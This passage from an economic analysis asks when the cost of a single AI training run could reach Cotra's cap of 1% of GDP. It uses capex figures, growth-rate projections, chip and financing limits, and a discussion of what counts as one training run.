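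Most of this money doesn't pay for training the largest models. By Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and $51.1 billion (65%) of that went to its cloud business. Some of the rest went to things unrelated to AI, such as warehouses. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to cloud customers, and the other half serves both its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and internal systems such as those that recommend videos. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

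Cloud spending can still pay for training, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI therefore also estimated AI developers' shares of the world's working AI compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it for research, training and serving customers combined. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the total between them.

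The industry total doesn't refute Cotra's cap, because the cap limits the compute for one training run. The four companies' capex in 2025 was more than 800 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's run, but it bought hardware that will be used for years on many tasks. The low cost of a single run doesn't confirm the cap either, because a run in 2025 could have cost the same with a cap of 0.1% or 10% of GDP, or with no cap.

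Current capex weakens one assumption behind the argument from the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, that only a national effort can mobilise spending on that scale. Each programme took 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, and four private companies now spend more than five times that share without a government programme to organise them. Like the railway builders, though, these companies expect customers to pay for what they build. Their willingness to buy hardware that many customers can use is much weaker evidence of how much they would risk on one model.

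### How Cotra's near-term forecast has fared

Cotra forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, or $1.23 billion at 2025 prices, which is two and a half times the estimated cost of Grok 4. Her more conservative forecast of $300 million, or $370 million at 2025 prices, is a quarter below that estimate. If another developer spent more on a run in 2025 and nobody published an estimate, her main forecast was closer than this comparison suggests.

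Her main forecast was only months early. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4 onwards, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for the period since 2016, a training run would have reached $1.23 billion in about August 2026. Two other forecasts came closer. Cottier's best guess of $380 million, made in 2023, was about a fifth below Grok 4's cost, and Hadshar's $650 million was a third above it. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, $35 million, was one-fourteenth of what Grok 4 cost half a year later.

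The cost of the most expensive known training run rose from $40 million for GPT-4 to $490 million for Grok 4 in 28 months, doubling about every eight months. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found the same rate for the largest models. Cotra had expected the cost to double about every six months up to 2025.

Her two-year doubling time applies only after 2025, and there are no reliable run costs for that period. The best available evidence is companies' total spending on compute. Brockman's $50 billion for 2026 is three times what OpenAI spent in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

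Spending that doubles every two years grows only 1.4-fold a year. OpenAI's compute spending tripled in one year, so if spending on its largest run grew only 1.4-fold, the run's share of the total fell by more than half. This is possible, because the companies need more and more compute to serve their customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Even so, Cotra's growth rate after 2025 looks too low so far.

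### When a run would cost 1% of GDP

In 2025, 1% of US GDP was $308 billion, about 630 times the cost of Grok 4's run. If run costs grow 2.4-fold a year after inflation and the economy grows 2%, the time it takes to close the gap is:

**years = ln(308 ÷ 0.49) ÷ ln(2.4 ÷ 1.02) = 6.44 ÷ 0.856 ≈ 7.5**

Counting from July 2025, a run would reach the cap at the start of 2033. The next table shows when a run would reach it at other growth rates. The last column is for a world economy that grows 2.5% a year.

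| Yearly growth in run cost | Source of the rate | 1% of US GDP | 1% of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Cotra's path after 2025 | 2045 | 2049 |
| 2.4-fold | Run costs since 2016 (Cottier and colleagues) | 2033 | 2034 |
| 2.8-fold | Largest models (Cottier and Rahman) | 2031 | 2033 |
| 3-fold | OpenAI's compute spending | 2031 | 2032 |
| 4-fold | Anthropic's compute spending | 2030 | 2031 |

The starting cost affects the date less than the growth rate does. If Grok 4 cost twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, the date in the second row would be about ten months earlier. If a developer had instead spent $3.8 billion on a run at the end of 2026, the date would be early 2032.

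Cotra assumed that training run costs would double every two years. If they instead grow 2.4-fold a year, spending would reach the cap about twelve years earlier. Her choice of percentage would then affect forecasts for the mid-2030s, which it hardly affects in her own model.

All the dates before 2035 require an enormous amount of hardware. In 2033, 1% of US GDP would be about $357 billion in 2025 dollars. If a three-month run at that cost used up 8% of the hardware's price, the cluster would have to be worth about $4.5 trillion, an eighth of that year's US GDP. At Epoch AI's typical price of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would need nearly 120 gigawatts. The 99 large data centres that Epoch AI covers total 15.7 gigawatts. A year-long run would need a cluster worth about $1.3 trillion and about 34 gigawatts, still fifteen times the planned size of Fairwater.

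The supply of chips could slow spending on training runs well before that. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend over $4 trillion in 2029, about an eighth of US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

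A shortage can also bring spending closer to the cap by raising prices, an effect Davidson's model leaves out. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

Revenue is another limit. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion in May 2026, and a training run at the 2033 cap would cost about eight times that. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, so an eightfold increase by 2033 is plausible. But the run would then use all of that revenue, and the company would need outside funding for experiments, staff, serving customers and everything else.

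The cloud companies are already running short of spare cash. Free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after capex, fell to $62 billion for the four largest spenders in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, and Bank of America expects their capex in 2027 to exceed their cash income by about $163 billion. After the third-quarter results, the combined market value of the largest technology companies fell by almost $900 billion, according to Finance.ua.

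Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues, using Anthropic as its example, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute at the leading developers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, likewise told investors that the company could fund its plans. Neither claim covers an increase anywhere near 630-fold in the cost of a training run. Lenders willing to finance the data centres of 2027 may still refuse to finance one that costs a hundred times as much.

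### What counts as one run

Cotra's cap applies to the compute for the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on final runs with the rest of three developers' R&D compute spending. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from the companies' stock market listing documents and worked out the cost of the final runs from published models.

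| Company | Period of the spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | R&D compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216m | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The rest went on experiments at different scales, unreleased models and the production of artificial training data. Since the final runs in the table cover every model released in the period, the largest run alone accounted for an even smaller share. Cotra assumed that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, including salaries. OpenAI's spending on compute alone exceeds that range. But the evidence comes from only three companies, and some of the research they paid for will benefit later models.

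Reinforcement learning makes it unclear what counts as the final run. In pre-training, developers train a language model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This second stage used to be small, but xAI spent as much compute on it as on pre-training for Grok 4, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a brief summary of a technology programme. If both stages cost the same and only pre-training counted as the run, Grok 4's run would have cost $245 million.

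A dollar also buys less computation in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the model has to generate many long answers, which chips do less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that developers achieve 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training but, in their main description, only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of these ranges, each operation costs about twice as much in reinforcement learning. A forecast that converts a dollar cap into FLOP at the pre-training price would therefore overestimate how much computation the budget can buy.

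It is also unclear where a training run starts and ends. A developer can train one base model and release several versions of it, each with further training. Denain and Wu count the base model only once, which makes the later versions look cheap. A forecaster who adds the base model's cost to each version gets a higher cost for the newest one, although the developer's spending is the same either way.

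The cost of a training run can also leave out the cost of producing its data. If an older model writes the examples a new one learns from, the cost of that computation may be recorded as research, as part of the older model's running costs, or in another company's accounts. Anthropic said that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train its own models. The cost of MiniMax's final training runs doesn't include what Anthropic spent to create Claude.

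A cap on training spending also excludes inference (running a finished model), even though inference can replace some training, as it does in Davidson's forecasting model. Meta told investors that its Muse model was very compute-intensive to run and that the company hoped to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

The date when training spending reaches 1% of US GDP depends on what counts as training spending. If all of OpenAI's R&D compute counted as the training run, the amount would be about ten times as large and, growing 2.4-fold a year, would reach the cap 2.7 years sooner. If OpenAI's entire compute bill counted and kept tripling each year, it would be $150 billion in 2027 and $450 billion in 2028, when 1% of US GDP will be roughly $350 billion.
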